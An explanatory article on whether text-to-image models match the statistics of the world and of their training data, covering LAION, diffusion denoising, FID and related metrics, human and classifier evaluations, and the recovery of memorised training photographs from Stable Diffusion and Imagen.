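# Do text-to-image models reproduce the visual statistics of the real world?

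## The world, the training data and the model's pictures

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The first to reach a wide public were DALL-E 2 from the American company OpenAI, Midjourney, and Stable Diffusion from the London company Stability AI, all in 2022. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Many of those pictures are photographs of real things, so training gives the models a good deal of information about the world. One can ask how well their output matches the world, for example whether they draw women as scientists about as often as women are scientists, or whether the shadows in a scene agree with each other. "Visual statistics" means how often a thing appears in pictures and what appears along with it.

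People who write about these models tend to describe them as mirrors, copyists or averagers. Two companies have used the mirror comparison to defend themselves. When Bloomberg found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion drew politicians, lawyers, judges and chief executives mostly as men with light skin, a Stability AI spokesperson answered that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on", according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Prisma Labs, whose portrait app Lensa runs on Stable Diffusion, made the much larger claim that its pictures reflect humankind. *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024) analyses 135 press articles about Lensa. In one of them, the company blamed the app's sexualised pictures of women on unfiltered online data, which had brought in "the existing biases of humankind". Critics use the mirror comparison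 too. In Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, Eryk Salvaggio calls every generated picture "an infographic about the dataset" and sets out a method for working out what the dataset contains from a batch of pictures.

*We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* (Butterick, 2023) takes the copyist view. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who helped three artists sue Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, calls the model a "21st-century collage tool" that stores compressed copies of its training pictures and recombines them. Brooks (2023), testifying for Stability AI before a US Senate committee, instead described the software as learning relationships between words, ideas and visual features. The filmmaker and essayist Hito Steyerl is the main proponent of the averager view. Steyerl writes in *Mean Images* that generated pictures "converge around the average,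 the median" and resemble the composites of Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician and eugenicist who superimposed portrait photographs to show the faces of supposed types.

### Three distributions and two gaps

Testing any of these claims requires frequencies from the world, the training distribution and the output distribution. The training distribution is how often each kind of picture, paired with each kind of caption, occurs in the data the model learned from. The output distribution is how often each kind of picture occurs when someone runs the model many times, with a fresh random starting point each time.

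Suppose, with invented numbers, that 48 per cent of the world's scientists are women, but that women appear in only 30 per cent of the photographs with "scientist" in the caption and 10 per cent of the pictures a model makes for the prompt "a scientist". The gap between the world and the data is 18 percentage points and the gap between the data and the output is 20, so the web and the model seem to contribute about equally to the shortfall. Measured as ratios, the model seems to contribute more, because women's share in the photographs is five eighths of their real share, while their share in the model's pictures is only a third of their share in the photographs. An audit that compares only the 10 per cent with the 48 per cent cannot separate the two contributions.

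"Biased" means something different at each gap. Across the world-to-data gap, it means that the photographs are an unrepresentative sample. A model that drew women in exactly 30 per cent of its pictures would match its data but still underrepresent women in the profession. Across the data-to-output gap, it means that the model's pictures don't match its training data. In the example, the model amplifies the imbalance in that data, and a more balanced set of photographs would not necessarily fix this. The two gaps can also cancel out. If a model trained on photographs with 30 per cent women drew women 48 per cent of the time, it would match the world but not its data, and the Stability AI defence would be false for that model.

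The world figure for scientists also depends on which countries and decade it covers. Web photographs span many years, and some of the people in white coats are models hired to pose.

Researchers have long suspected that imbalances in the training data carry over into the models, but they could rarely measure this because nobody had recorded who appears in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ask how much bias comes from the data and how much the model adds to the bias of the real world. To study the first question, they used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of people throughout LAION-400M, a large public dataset, and traced a good part of the models' gender bias to it.

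### How web pictures become training data

That dataset comes from LAION, a German organisation that Stability AI helped to fund. LAION searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt text, the short description a page's author can attach to an image for blind readers and search engines. It paired each picture with its alt text. According to Girrbach and colleagues, LAION first filtered the pairs by whether the text was relevant to the picture, then removed duplicates and low-quality entries. About 400 million pairs remained. LAION publishes the pictures' web addresses rather than the pictures themselves, so the collection shrinks as pages disappear. When Girrbach and colleagues collected their copy in September 2022, they recovered 90.7 per cent of it.

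A later collection, LAION-5B, has 5.8 billion pairs. According to The Baffler (2025), over 155 million of them came from Pinterest, where people save pictures they like, and 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops. Together the two sites supply about one pair in twenty, and neither collects pictures to record the world as it usually looks.

Pictures on the web are a skewed sample of the world before anyone crawls them for training data. People photograph weddings, summits and new haircuts far more than they photograph the drive to work. Sellers pose their goods, so a kettle in a shop picture is clean, alone on a white background and seen from its best side. These choices also affect how many people appear in a picture. Girrbach and colleagues found a person large enough to classify in 107.5 million of the pictures they studied, a little under three in ten, and in most of those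 only one person was visible.

Captions also add a skew, because people leave out what a viewer would take for granted. Somebody who posts a picture of a banana will hardly ever write that it is yellow, but may well write that it is green. Linguists and computer scientists call this reporting bias. In the scientist example, if writers tend to put "female scientist" under a photograph of a woman and just "scientist" under one of a man, a model will link "scientist" with men, even if the photographs are evenly split.

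*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found that the demographic mix of their pictures changed with the tone of the prompt. White people appeared more often in flattering pictures, and marginalised groups in unflattering ones. If the only problem were that the training data contain too few Black people, the models should draw too few of them whatever the prompt. The result is therefore some evidence that how the data pair words with pictures matters, as well as how many people from each group they show. The paper attributes the pattern to human reporting bias and social stereotypes in the training data, but the test cannot distinguish a stereotype in the captions from a real inequality that the photographs record accurately.

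It is easy to go wrong when comparing a model's pictures with its training data. Salvaggio prompted DALL-E 2 for studio photographs of humans kissing and got stiff, hesitant couples, all of them a man and a woman. A search of LAION for a similar phrase brought up stock photographs of actors, which might explain the stiffness. A search for the single word "kissing" brought up almost only women kissing women. But OpenAI has not published DALL-E 2's training data, and LAION is a different collection, so we can't tell from either search why the couples looked as they did. Even for Stable Diffusion, the right set of images to compare against is smaller than it looks. Salvaggio gives its training set as five billion images, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives 160 million for the version it studied.

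### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney are diffusion models, which Nasr and colleagues describe as "nothing more than image denoisers". Training repeats one small exercise an enormous number of times. The computer takes a clean picture $x$ from the training set, picks a noise level $t$ at random and draws a random value for every number in the picture. These random values are the noise, $\varepsilon$. Then it mixes the two:

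$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The quantity $a_t$ is 1 at noise level zero, where the picture is intact, and falls to 0 at the highest level, where only noise remains. When $a_t$ is 0.25, for instance, the picture has half its contrast and the noise has 87 per cent of its full strength. The network $f$ receives the mixture and the noise level, and its task is to output the noise. The training loss is its squared error:

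$$\lVert \varepsilon - f(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

After each attempt the computer adjusts the network's weights slightly to make this error smaller.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean picture, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,f(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

A network used this way is called the denoiser. Its estimate also gives the score, $(\sqrt{a_t}\,\hat{x} - x_t)/(1-a_t)$, which is the direction of change that makes the noisy picture more probable.

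To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise, and the denoiser estimates a clean picture from it. The computer moves the noisy image a short way towards that estimate, then runs the denoiser again at a lower noise level. Many versions also add back a little fresh noise before each new round. After tens or hundreds of rounds, no noise is left. Different starting noise usually leads to a different picture.

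The denoiser also takes text as an input. A separate language network, CLIP in Stable Diffusion, converts the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the denoiser receives the embedding of the noisy picture's caption, and so learns what kinds of picture go with what kinds of text. During sampling, it receives the embedding of the user's prompt instead.

The computer adds new noise to each picture on every training pass and then discards it. It therefore keeps no record of how noise changed each picture, contrary to Butterick's account, in which the program runs the recorded steps backwards to get a copy. Training leaves a set of weights, 890 million of them in Stable Diffusion according to Nasr and colleagues, or between five and six for each training picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so the model cannot hold a recognisable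 copy of every picture it trained on, even in compressed form. It can hold some, however, and Nasr and colleagues recovered near-copies of over a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

Some newer generators are autoregressive. They produce a picture as a sequence of pieces and predict each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* names Google's Parti, from 2022, as an early example. In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described the model's image generation as autoregressive, unlike DALL-E's. Outsiders could only guess at the rest of the design, and *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) lists several candidates for the component that produces the final image.

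The leading models of 2026 are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI would not say whether Images 2.0, released in April, uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. The model can plan a composition and search the web before it produces any pixels. Its successor, Images 2.5, took the top two places in the Artificial Analysis image ranking in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists broad sources of training data, such as the public internet and material from partners and users, and describes a monitor that blocks some finished pictures before anyone sees them. It does not name the architecture. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) describes diffusion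 as still the dominant method for generating images, video and sound. For closed models of any design, outsiders can measure how the output differs from the world, but they cannot determine how much of the difference comes from the training data and how much from the model.

### In what sense the model averages

The averager claim has a real mathematical basis in the training loss. Many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the denoiser has to return a single answer. Let $m$ be the mean of all the clean pictures compatible with the noisy one, each weighted by how probable it is given the noise. For any answer $g$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

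$$E\lVert x-g\rVert^2 = E\lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \lVert m-g\rVert^2$$

The part with $m$ alone does not depend on $g$, and the other part is zero only when $g$ equals $m$, so the best possible denoiser returns the mean. At high noise levels that mean is a blur, because almost every picture is compatible with the noisy input.

In a toy example, every picture in the collection has a single pixel, which is white (+1) in 70 per cent of pictures and black (−1) in the other 30 per cent. The table gives the best denoiser's estimates for two noisy pixels, with values +0.5 and −0.5, at decreasing noise levels.

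| $a_t$ | Estimate for +0.5 | Estimate for −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

At pure noise the estimate is 0.40, a light grey that no picture in the collection has. If the model jumped there in a single step, every output would be that grey. Instead it takes small steps. Each step makes the pixel slightly less noisy, so the next estimate averages fewer candidates, until only one remains. With an exact denoiser and small enough steps, 70 per cent of runs finish on white and 30 per cent on black, the same proportions as in the training data.

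If the only candidate clean pictures are those in the training set, every run has to end on one of them, so a model that perfectly matches the training data also only copies it. Minimizing the training loss would lead a network of unlimited capacity to this result. Real networks can produce new pictures because they stop short of that minimum, and their estimates allow for clean pictures that are not in the training set.

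One kind of average is the pixel average, which Galton made, and which Bloomberg made by aligning the generated faces for each occupation by their eyes, nose and mouth and averaging the colours. A pixel average need not resemble anything that exists, and e-flux's *Progression from the mean* compares it to the average South Korean household of 2.4 people. Diffusion models do not normally produce pixel averages. Butterick's own page illustrates the difference. Two faces blended pixel by pixel look like two translucent faces overlaid, while the same two blended in compressed form and then denoised give one convincing face.

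The average picture in a collection, the most probable picture and a typical picture can all be different. In a collection of black-and-white pictures with a hundred independent pixels, each white with probability 0.7, the average is an even grey. The most probable picture is entirely white, but it turns up only about three times in ten million billion. A typical picture has around 70 white pixels with 30 black ones scattered among them. Similarly, most photographs of people contain something uncommon, and a photograph in which every feature had its most common value would be rare.

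In the invented scientist data, the pixel average is a blurred, uneven mix of men and women, and the most frequent kind of picture shows a man. A model that draws women 10 per cent of the time has shifted towards the most frequent kind. Each of its pictures can be sharp and plausible, so only a count over many samples would reveal the shift. Guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, usually reduces variety and can cause this kind of shift.

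Steyerl also observes that the supposed averages drift towards extremes, such as anorexic body ideals. These ideals don't match the average of the world's bodies, but they might be much closer to the average of the pictures that people and advertisers choose to put on the web.

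## Automatic fidelity scores compared with human judges and with a classifier

Counting the women in a model's pictures of scientists checks for one difference, chosen in advance. The pictures can differ from a reference set in many other ways that nobody thought to count, so researchers also test whether two large sets of pictures could have come from the same distribution.

One way to compare real and generated pictures is to train a network to tell them apart and then test it on pictures it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are close, at least as far as that network can detect. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used descriptions of real photographs as prompts for current generators, and a classifier then separated the real pictures from the generated ones with very high confidence, although people find this hard. The test will therefore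 almost certainly find a difference, but it doesn't show what the difference is or whether it matters. Most researchers instead measure a distance between the two sets.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual automatic score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. To compute it, a program passes every real and generated picture through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a labelled collection of about 1.3 million pictures. The program keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer, called features, instead of the network's final classification. Two photographs of terriers differ in nearly every pixel but tend to have similar features.

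Next, the program summarises each set by the mean of its features and by their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, to each set. The last step is to compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

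Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\Sigma$ is a covariance, $r$ and $g$ denote the reference and generated sets, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match.

With only one feature, the formula shrinks to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature measures how crowded a scene is, and the reference photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that makes every scene half a unit too crowded has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it scores 0.25. A model that gets the average right but halves the spread has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and it also scores 0.25. In the reference set, about one photograph in 22 lies more than two units from the mean. With the spread halved, only about one picture in 16,000 does, so empty streets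 and packed stadiums have practically vanished. Someone who sees only the score has no way to tell this loss of variety from a uniform shift.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from different directions in feature space and checked whether the means or the spreads differed along each one. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with captioned photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. The FID was 14.6, and 24 per cent of it came from a single direction, which ran roughly from cluttered scenes to single subjects. The generated pictures had shifted by 0.69 standard deviations towards single subjects. Along another direction, which loosely mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the means agreed but the generated pictures had only 56 per cent of the variance of the COCO photographs.

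Stable Diffusion 1.5 has both faults relative to COCO. But COCO differs from both the real world and the model's training data, and shop pictures may tilt the training data towards single subjects too.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Four other measures score realism and variety separately. All start with a ball around each picture in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour from the same set, where $k$ is often 5. Together, the balls around the real pictures approximate the region where real pictures occur.

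| Measure | Definition | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated pictures that lie in the ball of at least one real picture | The model makes pictures unlike any real one |
| Recall | Share of real pictures that lie in the ball of at least one generated picture | The model leaves out some kinds of real picture |
| Density | Average number of real balls that a generated picture lies in, divided by $k$ | Generated pictures lie where real ones are rare or absent |
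| Coverage | Share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture | The model leaves out some kinds of real picture |

Density averages about 1 when the real and generated pictures come from the same distribution. High density with low coverage means that the generated pictures are mostly of a few common kinds. If both are low, the generated pictures don't closely resemble the real ones.

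Coverage requires only one generated picture per ball, so it responds weakly to wrong proportions. In the invented example of the scientists, women appear in 30 per cent of the photographs and 10 per cent of the generated pictures, and the model matches the photographs in every other way. With $k=5$ and sets of equal size, a perfect model has a coverage of about 0.97, because the chance that a photograph's five nearest neighbours are all real is one in 32. Near a photograph of a woman, generated pictures are only a third as common as real ones, so the chance that all five neighbours are real rises to $(3/4)^5$, or 24 per cent. Coverage of the photographs of women therefore falls to 0.76, but coverage of the whole set falls only from 0.97 to 0.92, even though the model generates only a third as many women as it should.

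The balls can also be far too large. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, constructed two pentagon-shaped sets of points that plainly do not coincide. Precision, recall and coverage were all 1, and the Fréchet distance was 0 because the two sets have the same mean and covariance. They then added noise to the compressed form of 5,000 pictures from LAION. The pictures visibly deteriorated, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 because each damaged picture still lay inside a ball. Instead of using balls, their alternative measures realism by the average distance from each generated picture to the nearest real one, and variety by the average distance from each real picture to the nearest generated one.

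### A model that only replays its training set

The standard protocol uses the training set as the reference, so a model can score well by copying training images. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "copycat" model that outputs only training images. Its features have the same mean and covariance as the reference, so its FID is 0.

Replaying a small part of the training set gets nearly as good an FID. Vashist and colleagues scored random samples of ImageNet's training pictures against the full training set of 1.2 million. A sample of 10,000 scored 4.13 and one of 50,000 scored 0.85. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, which are real photographs outside the training set, against the same reference. They got 1.68, which is higher, and so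 worse, than the score for the 50,000 training pictures.

Using held-out pictures as the reference helps less than expected. Jiralerspong and colleagues tried it on CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the copycat still scored better than the best real models. Training and held-out pictures come from the same distribution, so their means and covariances are very close.

Feature Likelihood Divergence, or FLD, uses the held-out pictures differently. It needs a training set, a generated set and a test set that the model never saw, and takes four steps:

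1. Extract features from all the pictures.
2. Centre a small Gaussian on every generated picture. The average of these Gaussians is an estimate of how likely the model is to produce any given picture.
3. Adjust the width of each Gaussian separately so that the training pictures become as probable as possible. If a generated picture is a copy of a training picture, the best width is close to zero, because a very narrow Gaussian gives an enormous density to the point it sits on.
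4. Compute how probable the test pictures are under the adjusted mixture.

A copycat's Gaussians have collapsed into spikes on the training pictures and leave almost no probability for the test pictures. A model that makes new and plausible pictures gets wider Gaussians that reach the test pictures. The score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p(\text{test pictures}) - C$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant that puts a perfect generator at zero. Lower is better.

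The generalisation gap is a model's FLD on training pictures minus its FLD on test pictures. It is negative when the generated pictures are closer to the training set than to the test set. Of six models compared on ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 had the best FLD, 1.98, but also the most negative gap, −0.99. FLD is most sensitive to realism, less to variety and least to novelty, except when every picture is a copy. A model that occasionally copies training pictures can therefore still score well. Finding those copies requires comparing individual pictures with the training set, as Carlini and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

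### Seventeen metrics against a thousand people

All these measures assume that distances between features correspond to differences a viewer perceives. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, with what was then the largest human experiment on generative models. The experiment covered 41 models: 13 trained on CIFAR10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the face collection FFHQ and 8 on a collection of bedroom photographs. Each model was trained only on its own dataset, so the training distribution was known exactly. None of them took written prompts. Many were diffusion models or GANs, an older kind of generator that learns by competing with a second network trained to spot its fakes. The researchers generated 100,000 images with each model.

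More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. Each participant saw pictures one at a time, half of them real training pictures and half from a single model, and judged whether each was real or fake. They did 40 practice trials and then 200 that counted, learning the correct answer after every one. The measure of realism was the human error rate, the share of wrong answers. A rate of 50 per cent would mean people were guessing, and only models trained on the tiny CIFAR10 pictures came near it.

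The researchers then computed 17 metrics, using features from up to nine networks. Some, such as FID, rank models by a single number, and others measure realism, variety, rarity or memorisation. With Inception features, no common metric correlated strongly with human judgement except on CIFAR10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on faces, yet FID often ranked GANs higher.

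Heat maps of which parts of a picture influenced the distance suggest why. With Inception, the most influential regions of face photographs were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms the most influential region was a single object. Inception was trained to recognise ImageNet's categories, so features that don't help with that have little effect on the score. DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million pictures, usually responded to the whole scene. Distances computed from its features agreed much better with the judges, and Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such metrics.

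Stein and colleagues found that variety did not account for the disagreement between FID and human judges. It could have done so without any fault in FID, because FID rewards variety, while someone judging single pictures can only rate realism. They measured the variety within each ImageNet category using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct pictures in a set. GigaGAN, for example, was further from the variety of the training data than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than many of them. The judges also didn't mistake unusual real photographs for fakes.

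Human judges also have limits, because they can find a model's individual pictures realistic even when the overall distribution is not. Stein and colleagues sampled DiT-XL-2 with both normal and strong guidance. People found the strongly guided pictures more realistic, but variety within categories fell and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. The judges saw one picture at a time, so they could not tell that the model kept making nearly the same one.

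The correlations come from only 8 to 13 models per dataset, so they are stronger evidence against Inception than for any precise ranking of the alternatives. FID is also sensitive to details that no viewer would notice. The same face model scored 4.30 or 5.30 depending on the method used to shrink the reference photographs.

Stein and colleagues also tested three automatic measures of memorisation, one of which counts overfitted Gaussians in an earlier version of FLD. They had found exact copies of training pictures in the output of most of the CIFAR10 models, but none of the measures reliably identified the models that copied most. Two of the measures gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training set with test pictures, which the models could not have copied.

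### What became of FID

Researchers added DINOv2 to their evaluations but kept FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports FID, precision, recall and the distance in DINOv2 features, citing Stein and colleagues. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) adds the DINOv2 distance and CMMD, which compares CLIP features without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

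On ImageNet, many recent generators have an FID around or below 1.5, better than the 1.68 of the real validation photographs. Yet in a study by Yang and colleagues, people chose the real photographs more often than images from even the most successful generator. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much FID can miss. The generator RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.48, about the same as the 1.49 of a separate set of real photographs, but by CMMD its images were about 150 times as far from the reference as those photographs were.

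Yang and colleagues also took a small generator with an FID of 3.31 and trained it further to minimise FID, which lowered the score to 0.81. Its pictures improved, but versions trained on the features of newer networks had better-formed objects despite much worse FIDs, up to 7.71. DINOv2 distance has the same weakness. Training on DINOv2 features cut the generator's DINOv2 distance from 10.1 to 2.1 times that of real validation photographs, but its distance in the features of another network, MAE, only fell from 13.8 to 10.9 times. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest averaging such ratios over six networks, though they don't regard even that average as a replacement for human judges.

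FID can also get worse as pictures become more appealing. When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, the pictures scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, but their FID against COCO rose, meaning they were less like ordinary photographs. Two thirds of the rise in FID was along the direction from cluttered scenes to single subjects.

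### Training a classifier on generated pictures

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of difference without computing a distance. It trained a classifier, a network that names the object in a picture, only on generated pictures and then tested it on real photographs. The classifier should recognise real golden retrievers if the generated pictures show them in all the poses, places and lighting in which people photograph them, but it should often fail if they show the same dog in the same pose every time.

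The researchers used 13 openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, using the category's name as the prompt, low guidance, and, for most models, 50 denoising steps. They then trained a new ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each model's 100,000 pictures. The table gives the accuracy of some of these classifiers on real photographs and on new pictures from the model that generated their training pictures. Random guessing would be 0.5 per cent accurate.

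| Source of training pictures | Release | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on pictures from the same source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| FLUX-dev | August 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
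| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Classifiers trained on images from the oldest model were the most accurate, and those trained on images from the newest were the least accurate. The decline wasn't smooth, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two models from the year before. Versions that developers had trained further to generate images in very few steps did worse than their originals. The fast version of Stable Diffusion XL gave an accuracy of 10.3 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for the original. The trend also appeared when the researchers trained networks to locate objects or trace their outlines. Models that followed prompts more faithfully on standard benchmarks tended to give less accurate classifiers.

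The high figures in the last column show that the classifiers had learned. Classifiers trained on real photographs also recognised the generated pictures well, so most of the pictures were good examples of what the prompt asked for. The problem was the set as a whole, because the newer models usually put the object in the centre, in clear view, against a blurred or plain background. A classifier trained only on such pictures is badly prepared for real photographs.

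Density and coverage, which the researchers computed from CLIP features, fit this explanation. Accuracy on real photographs was higher for models with lower density and higher coverage. Many of the weak models had high density and low coverage, which means their pictures were concentrated in a small part of the range of real ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana had low values for both, which suggests that their pictures looked different from real ones and were also less varied.

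Longer prompts helped a great deal. The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering its foreground, background and visible objects, and used these descriptions as prompts. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy improved, most of all for the models that had done worst with bare category names. Using only 100 descriptions per category, with five pictures for each, hurt these models more than the others. They can evidently generate a wide range of scenes, but only do so when the prompt asks for it. Fine texture hardly improved with longer prompts.

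The descriptions behind this gain came from real photographs, so they carried some of the real distribution. The paper calls this a best case and impractical, since someone who needs synthetic pictures usually has no such photographs to describe.

Some of the failures may simply come from ambiguous category names, such as "crane", "drumstick" and "nail". If a model draws chicken legs for "drumstick", a classifier trained on those images will learn nothing about drumming. But only a minority of the 200 names are ambiguous, too few to account for a fall from 45.5 to 9.9 per cent.

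It is harder to say where the narrowness comes from. ImageNet is a sample of web photographs with its own biases, and these models trained on other collections. Newer models may have learned from more carefully selected pictures, or their developers may have tuned them more heavily towards what people like, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Scott Geng and others that comes closer to locating the source. In that study, classifiers trained on pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data consistently did better than classifiers trained on its output, so at least part of the loss in that case occurred between the data and the output.

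### When the training set is secret

Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison for most commercial models because the training data are not available. They can still compute FID, precision, recall, density and coverage against another reference, such as COCO, but the scores then reflect both how the training data differ from COCO and how the model's images differ from the training data. *DynEval* (2026) considers FID and similar scores unsuitable for open-ended text-to-image models, partly because they depend on reference pictures. The scores remain useful for comparing two versions or settings of a model against the same reference.

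FLD has no such workaround. It fits the widths of its Gaussians to the training pictures, so it cannot detect copying without them.

A test with human judges needs only some real photographs to mix in with the generated ones. The judges' answers can show that individual pictures from a closed model pass as photographs, but not whether the model copied a real photograph, since a perfect copy would fool every judge.

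The classifier test needs labelled real photographs and very many generated pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues left out closed models, noting that access to them at that scale is limited. Poor accuracy on real photographs would show that the model's pictures lack something that real ones have, but not whether the training pictures lacked it too. Companies may also filter the results, as OpenAI does, so outsiders would collect only a selection of what the model makes.

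The Vendi score needs no reference pictures because it compares the generated pictures only with each other. It could show, for example, that a hundred pictures from a closed model are as varied as five distinct ones. Whether five is too few depends on how varied the training pictures with similar captions were, which only the developer of a closed model can check.

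## Recovering training photographs from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Because scores such as FID can miss occasional copies, researchers have to look for them one by one. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues searched for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen, which Google had not released. They prompted the models with captions from the training data and checked whether the output matched the original pictures. Stable Diffusion's training set contained a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced nearly the same portrait.

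### What counts as a copy

Saving a photograph as a JPEG file slightly changes most of its pixels, so a definition that demanded identical pixels would miss obvious copies. Nasr and colleagues instead measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a picture, each between 0 and 1, so the distance is a kind of average difference per value. JPEG compression at quality 50 changes a picture by about 0.02, and the two Lotz portraits are 0.031 apart. Nasr and colleagues set the limit for a copy at 0.15, or about 38 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

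They also required that the method for producing the copy not use the training picture as an input. Existing search methods can find a text embedding that makes a model generate something close to almost any picture, even one that was never in the training data. That only shows the range of things the model can draw. If an ordinary prompt returns one particular photograph again and again, the model must have learned that photograph.

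This definition is narrow. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable Obama, but the picture was more than 0.3 from every training picture, so it doesn't count as a copy. A distance limit can also catch pictures that aren't copies. On CIFAR10, even a limit of 0.05 mostly picked out blue skies and green landscapes, because one blue sky is close to any other. For that dataset, the researchers compared the distance to the nearest training picture with the average distance to the 50 nearest. They counted one generated picture as a copy because it was 0.07 from its nearest training picture and more than 0.2 from almost all the others. They didn't count another, which was only 0.06 from its nearest training picture, because it was about as close to many other skies.

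### Searching 175 million outputs

Earlier work had suggested that models are far more likely to memorise pictures that occur many times in the training data. Nasr and colleagues therefore began by looking for near-duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training pictures. Comparing them all pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they compared CLIP embeddings, which describe each picture with 512 numbers. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, 175 million in all, using a sampler that saves time by taking fewer and larger denoising steps.

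The researchers then looked for copies among these outputs. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, so if many runs with one caption give the same one, the model most likely learned that image from the training set. The researchers flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were all nearly identical to one another.

To decide whether two outputs were nearly identical, they divided each picture into 16 tiles, measured the distance between each pair of corresponding tiles, and used the largest. Measuring the distance between whole pictures had produced too many false matches, often because the pictures shared a grey background. If one tile differs by 0.4 and the rest match exactly, the whole-picture distance is only 0.1, but the tile distance is 0.4.

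Until this point, the method had used the captions but not the training pictures. The researchers then compared the flagged outputs with the training pictures. They found 94 within a distance of 0.15 of a training picture, and all 94 also looked like copies. They inspected the 1,000 most promising outputs and found 13 more that were plainly copies despite a larger distance, for a total of 107. An earlier version of the paper gives the total as 109, but it reports the same two counts, which add up to 107. The flagging was also precise, with no false alarms among the 50 strongest candidates.

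Of the recovered pictures, 58 per cent were photographs of a recognisable person, 17 per cent showed products for sale and 14 per cent were logos or posters. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

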